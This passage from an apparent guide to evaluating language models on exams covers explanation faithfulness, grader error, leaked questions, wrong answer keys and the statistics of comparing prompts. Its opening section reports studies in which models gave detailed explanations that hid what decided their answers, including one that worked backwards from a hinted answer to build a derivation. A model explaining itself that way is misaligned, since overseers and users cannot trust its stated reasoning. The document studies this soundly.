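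*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on whether a model's explanation shows how it reached its answer. In one from 2023, Miles Turpin and others gave models worked examples in which the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter on the next question too, even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed reasons for the wrong option.

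Reasoning models mention such influences more often, but far from always. In 2025, Yanda Chen and others put a suggested answer into the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another experiment, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model.

Researchers can also look inside the model. Jack Lindsey and others gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation with an intermediate value of 0.8 and a final answer of 4. Its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the 4 to find an intermediate value that would lead there.

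These experiments show that an explanation can leave out what decided the answer. They don't show how often this happens on an ordinary exam, where nobody has planted a hint. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that hint tests can overstate the problem, because an explanation may omit the hint and still contain steps that the model used. But some influences are present without anyone planting them. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to choose the last option when it saw only the answer options from the Ukrainian judges' exam.

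Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it names all the factors that mattered to the answer and describes their roles correctly. They argue that a written chain of thought can't be taken to meet this standard without further tests, and that many researchers assume it does. By their count, 14 of 35 recent papers on medical AI built methods or safety arguments on that assumption.

Other researchers reply that written reasoning is more informative when a problem is too hard to solve in one step, because the written steps are then part of the computation. Barez and colleagues accept that this can happen and suggest judging faithfulness task by task. The written work for the half-life calculation is therefore more likely to have affected the answer than an explanation of why neutrons can't be accelerated, which a model can give from memory. This fits the finding that explaining raises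 scores mainly on calculations.

This argument is weaker for current models on multiple-choice exams, for two reasons. A reasoning model can do the necessary work in its hidden reasoning and write the visible explanation after it has settled on an answer. Individual steps also matter less when the model can choose from a list of options. *ReasoningFlow (2026)* reports that most of the wrong steps in models' reasoning played no part in the final answer. On GPQA, a model could write down a molecule's structure incorrectly and still choose the right option. A correct answer after an error was much less likely on competition mathematics problems without options.

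There is no agreed way to measure faithfulness. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, found that different faithfulness metrics can disagree substantially about the same explanations. Editing the steps can also mislead, because the model's answer may change if the edited text looks unlike anything it would write, rather than because the step mattered.

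### What marking explanations adds and costs

Balepur and colleagues propose asking models to justify their choices and marking the justifications too. Testers can then spot a gap in knowledge when a right answer has a weak justification, and give partial credit when a wrong answer has a strong one. On the engineering questions, GPT-3.5 would have lost credit for its 1,320 and GPT-4 would have gained some for its Biot number.

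A correct explanation can be useful even if it didn't cause the answer, because a doctor can still check the suggested diagnosis against the stated reasons. But someone who wants to predict how the model will do on the next patient needs to know how it actually reached the answer. A model that recognised a familiar case may write a textbook explanation and then fail when the case is slightly different.

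Asking for more explanation can also change the score. On the Spanish residency exam, giving a reason for every option lowered accuracy by four or five percentage points for three of the models and by 15 points for Gemma-3-27B, from 77% to 62%. The models whose explanations were marked had therefore given somewhat different answers than they would have in an ordinary exam.

The other drawback is grader error. In *From Scores to Steps (2025)*, a study of medical calculations, experts agreed with each other on 85% to 96% of their marks, depending on the stage of the calculation. A model grader agreed with experts on 78% to 98%. Agreement was lower in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, where two Claude models labelled the explanations behind GPT-5.2's correct answers on Spanish health exams. Their agreement (κ) was 0.65 for the kind of reasoning and 0.42 for faithfulness,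 and no clinician validated the labels. The studies differ too much for an exact comparison with the κ of 0.95 for answers on the economics exam. But it makes sense that graders agree least about faithfulness, since they can't see it in the text.

Grader error matters most when flawed explanations are rare. Let f be the true share of correct answers with flawed reasoning, t the share of flawed explanations that the grader catches, and r the share of sound explanations that the grader wrongly rejects. The reported share m is then

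m = f·t + (1 − f)·r

Suppose 10% of explanations are flawed, and a grader rejects 90% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones. It would reject 18% of all explanations (9% + 9%), nearly twice the true rate of flawed ones, and half of those it rejected would be sound. With a grader like this, Gemma-3-27B's 13% on the Spanish exam would mean a true rate of about 4%.

A tester can correct for this by having experts mark a sample of the same explanations, estimating t and r from the results, and solving for f:

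f = (m − r) / (t − r)

In the example, this gives (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 10%. The sample has to include enough flawed explanations to estimate t. If only one in ten is flawed, 200 randomly chosen explanations will contain about 20.

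## Leaked questions and wrong answer keys

A score can be misleading even if the tester reads and marks every response correctly, because the exam itself may be flawed. A model that saw the questions during training will probably score too high, and a good model will score too low if some of the official answers are wrong.

### How a leaked question raises a score

An exam question can appear in a model's training data in several forms. The simplest is the exact text, such as the neutron question followed by its answer key. After enough repetitions, "neutrons" becomes the most likely continuation, regardless of what the model has learned about charge. A near copy, such as a question about which particle an electric field can't deflect, may help almost as much. Commentary may too, such as a post on an exam preparation site about why candidates wrongly pick positrons.

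Commentary also teaches some physics, and human candidates practise on past papers too, so there is no sharp line between contamination and study. But a model's score on questions it was trained on predicts its performance on other questions less reliably.

Suppose a share L of the questions leaked, and the model answers those with accuracy m and the rest with accuracy a. Then

score = (1 − L)a + L·m

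If a fifth of the questions leaked, and a model answers 95% of those correctly but only 70% of the rest, it scores 75%, five points too high. If it answers 95% of the rest correctly, the same leak can add at most one point.

Even an exam that few people sit can leak, because exam boards publish past papers and sample questions for practice. In *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, Ul Haq and Cabot (2026) collected 30 sample exams with 1,171 questions from the international board that certifies software testers, which also posts the answers. The medical questions that Nananukul and Kejriwal used come partly from Indian entrance exams and a question bank for US licensing candidates, and many websites carry copies.

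### Checks for leaks

Each of the usual checks can find one kind of leak and miss others.

| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for the question | Exact or nearly exact copies | Paraphrases and commentary |
| Give the model half of the question and ask for the rest | Word-for-word memory | Memory of the answer without the wording |
| Compare exams from before and after the training data ends | Any advantage from having seen the older exam | Differences in difficulty, and old questions reused in the new exam |
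| Reword the stem | Dependence on the exact wording | Remembered explanations of the answer |
| Shuffle the options | Memorised letters | Memorised option text, such as "neutrons" |
| Regenerate the question with new numbers | Memorised results | Leaks in questions that need no calculation |

Only people who have the training data can search it for leaked questions. *MedPRMBench* (2026), which introduces a set of medical reasoning problems, compared its training and test questions after standardising the text, and removed nine overlaps. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial models, because the companies don't disclose what they trained on.

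Researchers can test any model for memorised questions by asking it to complete them. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave 12 models the first half of each of 180 medical questions and asked for the rest, once naming the dataset and once mentioning only a medical exam. If the models had memorised the text, the name should have helped. On a scale from 0 to 100 for shared wording, the completions averaged 22.4 with the name and 22.3 without it. Only 10 of the 2,160 completions with the name came close to the original wording, as did 4 of the completions without it. In an older experiment they cite, researchers hid one wrong option in each MMLU question, and GPT-4 reproduced it word for word 57% of the time.

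Reconstructing a hidden question from its answer options might also be a sign that a model has memorized it. Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 review 120 successful reconstructions twice. Both times, it classified 107 as inferable from the options and textbook knowledge, and it found no distinctive details from the original questions. This is weak evidence against memorization, because the prompt had told the models not to invent patient details. The models also scored 7.4 points higher on questions they could reconstruct, but this advantage disappeared after adjusting for question difficulty.

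### Scores on fresh and altered questions

The best models still score very highly on exams they can't have seen. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) tested 12 models on six Japanese financial exams held between May and August 2026, after the reported end of every model's training data. Claude Fable 5 averaged 95.8% and GPT-6 Astra 93.6%. On the all-multiple-choice accountancy exam, they scored 97.1% and 96.8%. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, averaged 83.4%. The top models therefore don't need leaks to score above 90%, but without scores on older editions, these results can't show whether the models would have done better on leaked questions.

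In one direct comparison, Ku found that GPT-5 scored 98.7% on the law school admission test released after its training data ended and 98.8% on older tests. Ku also found that shuffling the answer options had no meaningful effect.

Accuracy fell more on altered questions in Ul Haq and Cabot's study. They took, for each of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, 87 questions the model had answered correctly, and changed each question in up to six ways. The changes included using synonyms, adding irrelevant sentences, reordering the options and replacing all the options so that "none of the above" was right. GPT-5 answered 93.6% of the 515 altered questions correctly and Gemini 91.5%.

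These drops of 6.4 and 8.5 points are a poor measure of memorisation. The experiment left out every question a model had first got wrong, so altering the questions could lower a score but never raise it. Harmless rewording also turns some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, as it did on the Scrum exam. The largest group of GPT-5's errors, 12 of 33, came from the "none of the above" version, which is harder for reasons unrelated to memorisation. Synonyms alone caused three errors for GPT-5 and eight for Gemini, out of roughly 86 questions each. To isolate the effect of memory, a tester would have to alter a random sample of questions, including those the model got wrong, and compare the result with a second run of the originals.

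Changing the numbers is a stricter test for calculations. If the half-life question gave a physical half-life of 8 hours and an effective one of 3 hours, the answer would be 1 / (1/3 − 1/8), or 4.8 hours, and remembering "3 hours" would not help. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) uses programs to generate medical physics calculations with new numbers and no answer options. Twelve models scored between 33.3% and 100%, and the best four scored at least 99.3%. Memorised results can't explain those scores, although the models may have learned the methods from similar worked problems, as students do.

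Generating questions can also introduce new mistakes. Experts who audited 220 regenerated competition problems for *VeRA* (2026) found no mistakes, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 2%.

These studies give little reason to think that the best current models score high on professional exams mainly because of leaked questions. They provide less evidence about weaker models, whose scores a leak could raise more.

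### How many answer keys are wrong

Medical students who checked questions for *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) removed one about the nerve associated with chewing. The answer key listed the ninth cranial nerve, but the correct answer, the fifth, was also an option.

Other faulty questions have more than one defensible answer, or cannot be answered. One question in the software testing exams asks for a typical input device for games and offers a microphone, a steering wheel, a touch screen and a joystick. The keyed answer is the touch screen, though many candidates could reasonably choose the joystick. A physician who reviewed medical questions for *Medmarks* (2026) found one that refers to a summary missing from the dataset. Keys can also go out of date, so Sugiura and colleagues state in every prompt that the laws in force on a given date apply.

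The best-known audit of MMLU is MMLU-Redux, in which experts rechecked a sample of the questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite its estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors.

Experts working on *FindTheFlaws* (2025) marked 7 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, or 3.5%, as unreliable after disagreeing with the people who wrote them. Epoch AI has estimated that about 8% may be invalid, according to the website LabIndex.

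Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions in many fields, has far more faults. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check every question and answer, and used repeated attempts by several models as additional evidence. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. The team repaired 1,143 and listed the other 689 as uncertain. Fewer answers were wrong than these figures suggest, because some repaired questions had faults only in the published explanation, which doesn't affect the score.

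The effect on scores better shows how many faults mattered. After the repairs, GPT-5.2's score on the text-only questions rose by 9.95 points, from 33.4% to 43.3%. On the questions where the repair had changed the stem or the answer, it rose by 38.04 points, from 14.4% to 52.5%. If the whole gain came from those questions, they make up 9.95 / 38.04, or about 26%, of the text-only set. The gain may be somewhat exaggerated, because the models' own attempts helped to identify the faulty questions. But *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) separately checked 99 of the exam's physics questions and judged 16 of the official answers to be incorrect or physically impossible.

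Nananukul and Kejriwal used a model instead of clinicians to audit medical questions. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 612 of their 3,076 questions without seeing other models' answers, and a second reviewer tried to defend each answer key Claude had flagged.

| Questions reviewed | Number | Faults confirmed | Wrong or outdated key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all 12 models | 107 | 65 | 19 |
| Leading four models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 6 |
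| Solved by all 12 models | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 125 faults were ambiguities or equally good alternative answers. The 125 faults amount to 4.1% of all the questions, but most of the set wasn't audited. An auditing model may also share the tested models' mistakes. On 94 of the 107 questions that every model missed, at least eight models chose the same option, which could mean that the key was wrong or that the models had learned the same error.

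Many audits begin with the questions that models miss, to save experts time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found two wrong keys among 25 multiple-choice questions on a high-school statistics exam by checking the questions where at most one model's answer matched the key. This method can't find a wrong key that most models agree with, so its corrections nearly always raise scores. Other automatic signals also miss many faults. In a sample of 373 MMLU questions, the signals tested in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) found between two and four of the nine faults that experts had marked.

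### Why wrong keys matter most near the top

Let w be the share of questions with a wrong key, t the candidate's true accuracy on the others, and g how often the candidate picks the wrong key where there is one. Then

score = (1 − w)t + w·g

If 3% of the keys are wrong, a candidate who knows every answer (t = 100%, g = 0) scores 97%. The table shows the effect at other levels, assuming that the candidate is equally accurate on all questions and never chooses the answer given by a wrong key.

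| True accuracy | Score | Share of marked errors that were really correct |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58.2% | 4% |
| 90% | 87.3% | 21% |
| 99% | 96.0% | 75% |
| 100% | 97.0% | 100% |

Wrong answer keys have little effect on a weak model's score, but when a model is right 99% of the time, three out of four answers marked wrong are mistakes in the key. The results were similar on Nusrat's generated calculations, where the four best models had nine answers marked wrong between them. Four of those answers followed the official report on radiation shielding on points that the questions had misstated or left open.

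A score above 97% on this exam wouldn't mean that the candidate knew more than one who scored 97%. To score 98.5%, a candidate who got everything else right would have to match the answer key on half of the faulty questions. A model might do this because it memorised the key, or because it learned the same mistake as the question's author. If a question has two defensible answers, the model might also pick the official one by luck.

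GPQA Diamond's top score is already close to this limit. Vals AI lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45%, or 189 of 198 questions. If the seven questions that experts marked unreliable all had wrong keys, a perfect candidate would score 191, or 96.5%. If 8% of the keys were wrong, a perfect candidate would score only about 92%, less than the leading model. The model could have exceeded that limit without memorising keys, because an invalid question can still have an obvious intended answer. The 8% estimate may also be too high.

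Seven doubtful questions are worth 3.5 points on GPQA Diamond, and differences between prompts are often smaller than that. Changing the prompt moved GPT-5's score on the Scrum exam by less than a point. When a model gives the same answer under both prompts, a wrong key affects both scores equally, so the difference between them stays the same. But a better prompt can lead the model to change its answer from the one in the wrong key to the right one, and the model then loses a mark.

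Faulty questions may heavily affect close comparisons. In the medical audit, 13% of the questions on which the leading models disagreed had confirmed faults. Removing all 125 faulty questions raised every model's score by two to three points but changed the ranking of the 12 models only by separating two that had tied. If a new prompt raises an already high score by a few marks, testers should therefore read the questions whose marks changed before crediting the prompt.

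### Private or public questions

Keeping questions secret protects them from leaks but also keeps outsiders from checking the answers. Zhai and colleagues could correct errors in Humanity's Last Exam because they had its questions and official answers. If the exam had been secret, readers would have had to trust the official answers, and GPT-5.2's score would have stayed ten points lower.

Careful authors can miss their own mistakes. Nusrat compared the programs behind the medical physics questions with a second implementation on 60,000 generated questions. The answers agreed almost exactly, but both implementations followed the same written specification, so they shared its faults. Nusrat found the problems with the shielding questions only after the models had taken the test, by reading the official report itself.

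Some testers publish part of the exam. Nusrat released the programs and a set of practice questions but generates the real test from a secret key. Outsiders can check the method for faults, and Nusrat can generate a new exam from a new key if the current one leaks. Akimitsu published the economics exam's design, grading rules and results, and shares the 60 problems with researchers who agree not to republish them or train models on them. Even secret questions have to be sent to a model's provider during a test, so their secrecy depends partly on what the provider does with them.

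Sugiura and colleagues instead publish their questions and plan to replace them as new exams come out. A coding program converts each exam into a usable format, and a person spends about two hours checking the result against the original. Replacing the questions regularly limits the damage from leaks, but outsiders have had less time to find errors in a new exam's answer key.

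## How many questions and runs a comparison needs

Suppose a model takes a 100-question exam under two prompts. It gets 76 questions right when it gives only a letter and 81 when it explains its answers first. (GPT-4 also gained five points on the radiation oncology physics exam.) With explanations, the model gets nine questions right that it had missed and misses four that it had got right. This is weak evidence that explaining helps the model, but the same percentages on 1,000 questions would be strong evidence.

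### A gain of five points on 100 questions

An exam's questions are a sample of all the similar questions its authors could have written, and another sample would have given a different score. A 95% confidence interval shows how different. If testers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy. For a score p on n questions, the Wilson interval is

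(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. For 76 out of 100, it runs from 67% to 83%. For 81 out of 100, it runs from 72% to 87%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a simpler calculation, which reports each score with its standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), and takes 1.96 standard errors on either side as the interval. For the 76% score, this gives almost the same result as the Wilson interval, but it fails for a perfect score, where the standard error is zero. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, answered all 77 questions of a law school admission test correctly. The simpler interval for that score has no width, while the Wilson interval extends down to 95%.

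The intervals for 76% and 81% overlap widely, but that is a poor way to compare the two prompts. Both scores come from the same questions, so an easy set would have raised both. A paired analysis removes this shared luck by looking at the change on each question. If explaining gains b questions and loses c, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 9 and c = 4, the difference is 5 points, plus or minus 7. The true effect of explaining could therefore be anywhere from a 2-point drop in the model's accuracy to a 12-point gain. Without pairing, the margin would be plus or minus 11 points.

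The exact McNemar test asks how easily chance could produce the split of nine gains and four losses. It ignores the 87 questions whose mark stayed the same, because they add equally to both scores and don't favour either prompt. If the prompts were equally good, each of the 13 changed questions would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as nine to four is

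p = 2 × P(at least 9 heads in 13 tosses) = 2 × 1,093 / 8,192 = 0.27

A split like this would occur in about a quarter of experiments in which explaining made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if p is below 0.05.

On 1,000 questions with 90 gained and 40 lost, the difference is still 5 points, but the margin shrinks to 2.2 points and p falls below 0.0001. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so ten times as many questions cut it to about a third.

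### Choosing the number of questions in advance

Power is the probability that an experiment will detect a difference of a given size. If having the model explain its answers adds 5 points to the score and changes the marks on 13% of questions, a 100-question exam has a power of only about 29%, so most such experiments would miss the gain.

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed. For a power of 80% and the usual significance level of 0.05, it is

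n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²

where δ is the true difference and v is the variance of the change on each question. With one run per prompt, v is the share of marks that change minus δ². If 13% of the marks change, the formula gives these numbers:

| True difference | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 90 |
| 5 points | 400 |
| 3 points | 1,100 |
| 2 points | 2,500 |
| 1 point | 10,200 |

In Miller's own example, with slightly different assumptions, detecting 3 points takes 969 questions. He suggests that new exams should have at least 1,000.

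The number of questions a comparison needs depends as much on the share of marks that change as on the size of the difference. Turning on hidden reasoning changed about 4% of GPT-5's marks on the law school questions, while asking MedGemma-4B to reason step by step changed 30% of its marks on medical questions. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 780 questions at the first rate and 5,900 at the second. A tester can estimate the share of marks that change from a small pilot.

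Official guidance from NAAIMES recommends using power analysis to choose the number of questions, running each question several times, and reporting standard errors or confidence intervals with every result. The US standards agency NIST published draft guidance in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as a three-part document whose last part covers analysing and reporting results.

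### What more runs can and cannot fix

Several things would make a score come out differently if the tester repeated the experiment.

| Source of variation | Do more runs reduce it? | Do more questions reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model generates a different answer each time | Yes | Yes |
| The exam contains these questions and not others | No | Yes |
| Some questions share a passage or topic | No | Only if they bring new passages or topics |
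| The tester chose one wording of the prompt | No | No, this takes more wordings |

Miller's formula for a paired comparison separates the first two. If the tester runs each of n questions K times under each prompt, then

variance of the difference = (ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K) / n

Here ω² measures how much the true effect of the prompt varies between questions, and σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much the answers vary between runs of the same question under prompts A and B. Running each question more times shrinks only the σ terms, while adding questions shrinks the ω² term as well.

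Miller works through a case with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. With one run per question, the smallest difference a comparison can reliably detect is 13.2 points. Ten runs per question lower this to 7.5 points, but on the same assumptions even unlimited runs would not get it below 6.6. With 1,000 calls per prompt, running 1,000 questions once gives a standard error of 2.1 points, while running 100 questions ten times gives 3.8. Adding questions is therefore better than repeating them, if the tester can get more. Extra runs are useful when the exam has a fixed length.

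How much repeated runs help depends on the model and the exam. Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that, in paired comparisons, the variation between runs was usually larger than the variation between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models had to differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to reach significance. Pairing lowered this to 8 points, and combining pairing with repeated runs lowered it to between 2 and 4.

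Repeating a run on the same questions shows how much the model's answers vary, but not how much the result depends on which questions were chosen. Kassis ran 280 graduate-level questions three times, and the professional profile's lead over the plain prompt was 1.8 percentage points, then 0.0, then 0.4. The first lead was a difference of five questions. Even if the lead had been 1.8 points every time, the profile might have helped only on those 280 questions.

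Setting the temperature to 0 makes the runs agree without making the score more precise. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0% and 100% over the exam. At a temperature of 0 it always gives its more likely answer, so it is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Miller calculates that this triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of a single run was already 1/4, so a single run is no more precise than before, and averaging repeated runs no longer reduces the variance.

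NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of a February 2026 report, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact questions in a test) from generalized accuracy (performance on similar questions). In its analysis of GPQA Diamond, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Someone who claims that a prompt improves a model's answers on physics questions, and not just on these 100, needs the wider interval that accounts for the choice of questions.

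### Questions that share a passage or topic

If five questions concern the same passage, a model that misreads it may get all five wrong. They then contain less information than five unrelated questions. When every group has m questions and the results within a group have a correlation of r, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)r)

If the 1,000 questions in the example came in groups of five with a correlation of 0.2, the margin would widen from 2.2 to about 3 points.

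Miller found larger effects on real tests. DROP has 9,622 reading questions on 588 passages, and accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, making the test about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. On RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage, the standard error grew by only 10%. The law school test also has shared passages, but Ku used statistical tests that treat its questions as independent, so the reading comprehension results are probably somewhat less certain than they look.

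Several wordings of one question also form a group. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples questions together with all their paraphrases. It cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

Using more questions makes it possible to measure the effect of prompt wording more precisely, but doesn't remove it. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked small models to classify the sentiment of 500 texts under four prompts. The gap between the best and worst prompt was 8.4 points for Phi-4-mini, with an interval from 5 to 12, and 50 points for Mistral-7B, with an interval from 45 to 55. With 50,000 texts the intervals would be much narrower, but Mistral's score would still depend on the prompt. A tester has to try several wordings of both the answer-only prompt and the prompt that asks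 for an explanation before claiming that explaining helps in general.

### When a test finds no difference

The 100-question experiment found no significant effect of explaining, but its interval included a gain of 12 points, so it doesn't rule out an effect. With only ten questions, almost any effect would fail to reach significance.

To support a claim of no meaningful effect, the tester first states a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out differences beyond that margin in either direction. The usual version is two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which both succeed if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

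Suppose the margin is 2 points and two prompts get the same score, but 13% of the questions are marked right under one prompt and wrong under the other. On 100 questions, the 90% interval runs from −5.9 to +5.9 points, so the experiment can't establish equivalence. On 1,000 questions, the interval runs from −1.9 to +1.9, which is just narrow enough to establish it. A difference can also be real but negligible. If explaining answers raised the score by 0.8 points on 10,000 questions, the 95% interval would run from 0.1 to 1.5 points, which excludes zero but lies within the margin.

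Ku made nine comparisons between prompts for each model on 1,037 law school questions, using an equivalence margin of 2 points. All nine established equivalence for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which scored about 98%. Four did for QwQ-32B, which scored 93%, and none did for the two small models, which scored around 60%. This is probably because weaker models change more of their answers between prompts. On an exam of this length, if 2% of answers switch between right and wrong, the 90% interval extends 0.7 points to either side of the measured difference. If 35% switch, it extends 3 points to either side and is too wide to fit within the margin.

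Ku didn't attempt equivalence tests on the official exam because its 77 questions were too few. That exam also produced a false positive for a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The model scored 53.2% with the minimal prompt and 70.1% with the letter-only prompt, a gap of 13 questions, and the differences between its three prompts were significant (p = 0.010). On the longer exam, its three scores were within 1.5 points of each other. Ku tested eight models on the short exam. If prompts made no difference to any of them and the results were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about one in three.

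Researchers have to set the equivalence margin before they see the result, because otherwise they can choose one just wide enough to fit it. Kassis's interval for the effect of a professional profile ran from −1.5 to +0.2 points, so a margin of 1.6 points chosen afterwards would have allowed a claim of equivalence. Kassis set no margin in advance and did not claim equivalence.

### The same average from different models

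Models with the same average score can differ in how consistent they are between runs, just as they can between prompts. Suppose one model is always right on the same half of the questions and always wrong on the rest, while another has a 50% chance of getting each question right. A tester can't tell them apart from one run. On a second run, the first model gets the same mark on every question, while about half of the second model's marks change.

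The difference affects how much repeated runs help. On 100 questions, the first model's score has a margin of about 10 points however often the tester repeats the exam, because all the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. The second model's margin is also 10 points after one run, but it falls to 2 points after 25 runs.

NIST found a milder form of this contrast in real data. A group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Their answers to any one question were more consistent on the table problems than on the logic problems, but their success varied more from one table problem to the next.

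In their test with 25 attempts per question, Meincke and colleagues counted how many questions passed each of three thresholds:

- At the 51% threshold, the model has to be right in a majority of attempts, or at least 13 of 25.
- At the 90% threshold, it has to be right in at least 23 of 25.
- At the 100% threshold, it has to be right every time.

The next table shows the expected results for the two models above and for a third that is right 96% of the time on each question.

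| Model | Average | 51% threshold | 90% threshold | 100% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on half of the questions | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Right half the time on every question | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Right 96% of the time on every question | 96% | 100% | 92% | 36% |

The right measure depends on the use. The 51% threshold is enough for a system that takes a majority vote over many answers. The average suits a user who asks once and can't check the reply, and the 100% threshold suits someone who needs the same question answered correctly every time.

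A prompt's effect can depend on the threshold. Meincke and colleagues' step-by-step prompt lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 7.1 points at the 90% threshold, about half the drop at the 100% threshold. The same prompt raised o4-mini's score by 5.6 points at the 51% threshold but made no significant difference at the stricter ones.

The 100% threshold also gets harder to meet as the number of attempts rises. The third model in the table would meet it on 82% of questions with five attempts and on 2% with 100. These figures are therefore comparable only when the number of attempts is the same.

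When a model answers each of 100 questions 25 times, the 2,500 results are not independent, so Miller recommends averaging the scores for each question first and then calculating the standard error from the 100 averages. A more elaborate option is a multilevel model, which estimates the variation between runs, questions and topics together. *HiBayES*, a software package from the UK's AI Security Institute, fits such models and is meant for small or uneven datasets, where simple tests on averages can mislead.

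### Picking the best of many prompts

Reporting only the best of several prompts, as in Khan and colleagues' study of role prompts, inflates the score by an amount that depends on the length of the exam. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 76% on questions of this kind, and any two of them get different marks on 13% of the questions. On a 100-question exam, their scores will vary around their mean by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. The highest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best prompt will appear to score almost 81%, which is nearly the whole gain in the example even though all the prompts are equally good.

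| Prompts tried | Average inflation, 100 questions | Average inflation, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 points | 0.9 points |
| 20 | 4.8 points | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 6.4 points | 2.0 points |

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured it in systems that repeatedly rewrite their own prompts and keep the best version. The researchers chose rewrites using between 8 and 256 questions, then tested the chosen ones on other questions. The share of the apparent advantage that remained was about what a simple model of random noise predicts.

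*One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined models that turn text into numbers for search and similar tasks. For most of them, the published score was higher than the median score the researchers got with a range of prompts. The paper calls the selective reporting of one favourable prompt "prompt hacking". Testers can do this without intending to deceive anyone, since, as the paper notes, a developer may simply report whatever worked best during development.

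The remedy is again to choose the prompt on separate questions from those used for the final score. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the purpose is to keep the tester's choice from biasing that score, not to stop the model from learning the questions, since prompting doesn't train it. In the example, the winning prompt would score about 76% on new questions.

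NAAIMES calls tuning and reporting scores on the same questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests two to five questions for trying things out, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final score. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* requires a suitable baseline, a pilot study and precautions against test data leaking into development. It also requires researchers to report negative results, which shows readers how many prompts failed.

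On a short exam, such a split leaves few questions for the final score. A quarter of 100 questions is 25, and a paired difference of 5 points would then have a margin of 14 points. NAAIMES describes its percentages as a rule of thumb, and a tester with only five prompts to choose from could reasonably keep more questions for the final comparison.

Splitting the questions repeatedly makes better use of a small exam. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fix a shortlist of prompts and set aside questions that weren't used to find them. They then divide these questions at random many times. In each round, one part determines how much weight each prompt gets and the other part measures the result. The average over all rounds estimates how well the selection procedure works, rather than how well the highest-scoring prompt happened to do. In tests with eleven open-weight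 models on MMLU-Pro, reporting the highest-scoring prompt's score could overstate performance and change the conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt.

Another approach penalises prompts whose scores vary between runs. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) subtracts a multiple of the standard error from each prompt's average, picks the prompt with the highest result, and tests it on a held-out run. This protects against choosing a prompt because of lucky answers, but new questions are still needed to guard against one that happens to suit the exam.

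Selection also affects comparisons between models. Six models form 15 pairs, so testing each pair at the 0.05 level gives 15 chances to find a false difference. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compares six models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions and argues that a ranking needs both paired differences and a correction for the number of comparisons. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by 15 and requires a p-value below 0.0033.

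### Testing a role and an explanation together

Ku's structured prompt gave the model an expert role and also told it to reason in steps. Had it raised the score, nobody could have said which of the two was responsible. A two-by-two design avoids this by putting the same questions to the model under all four combinations. With invented scores on 1,000 questions, the results might be:

| | Answer only | Explained |
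|---|---|---|
| No role | 76% | 81% |
| Expert role | 77% | 84% |

Each effect is an average of two differences:

effect of explaining = ((81 − 76) + (84 − 77)) / 2 = 6 points

effect of the role = ((77 − 76) + (84 − 81)) / 2 = 2 points

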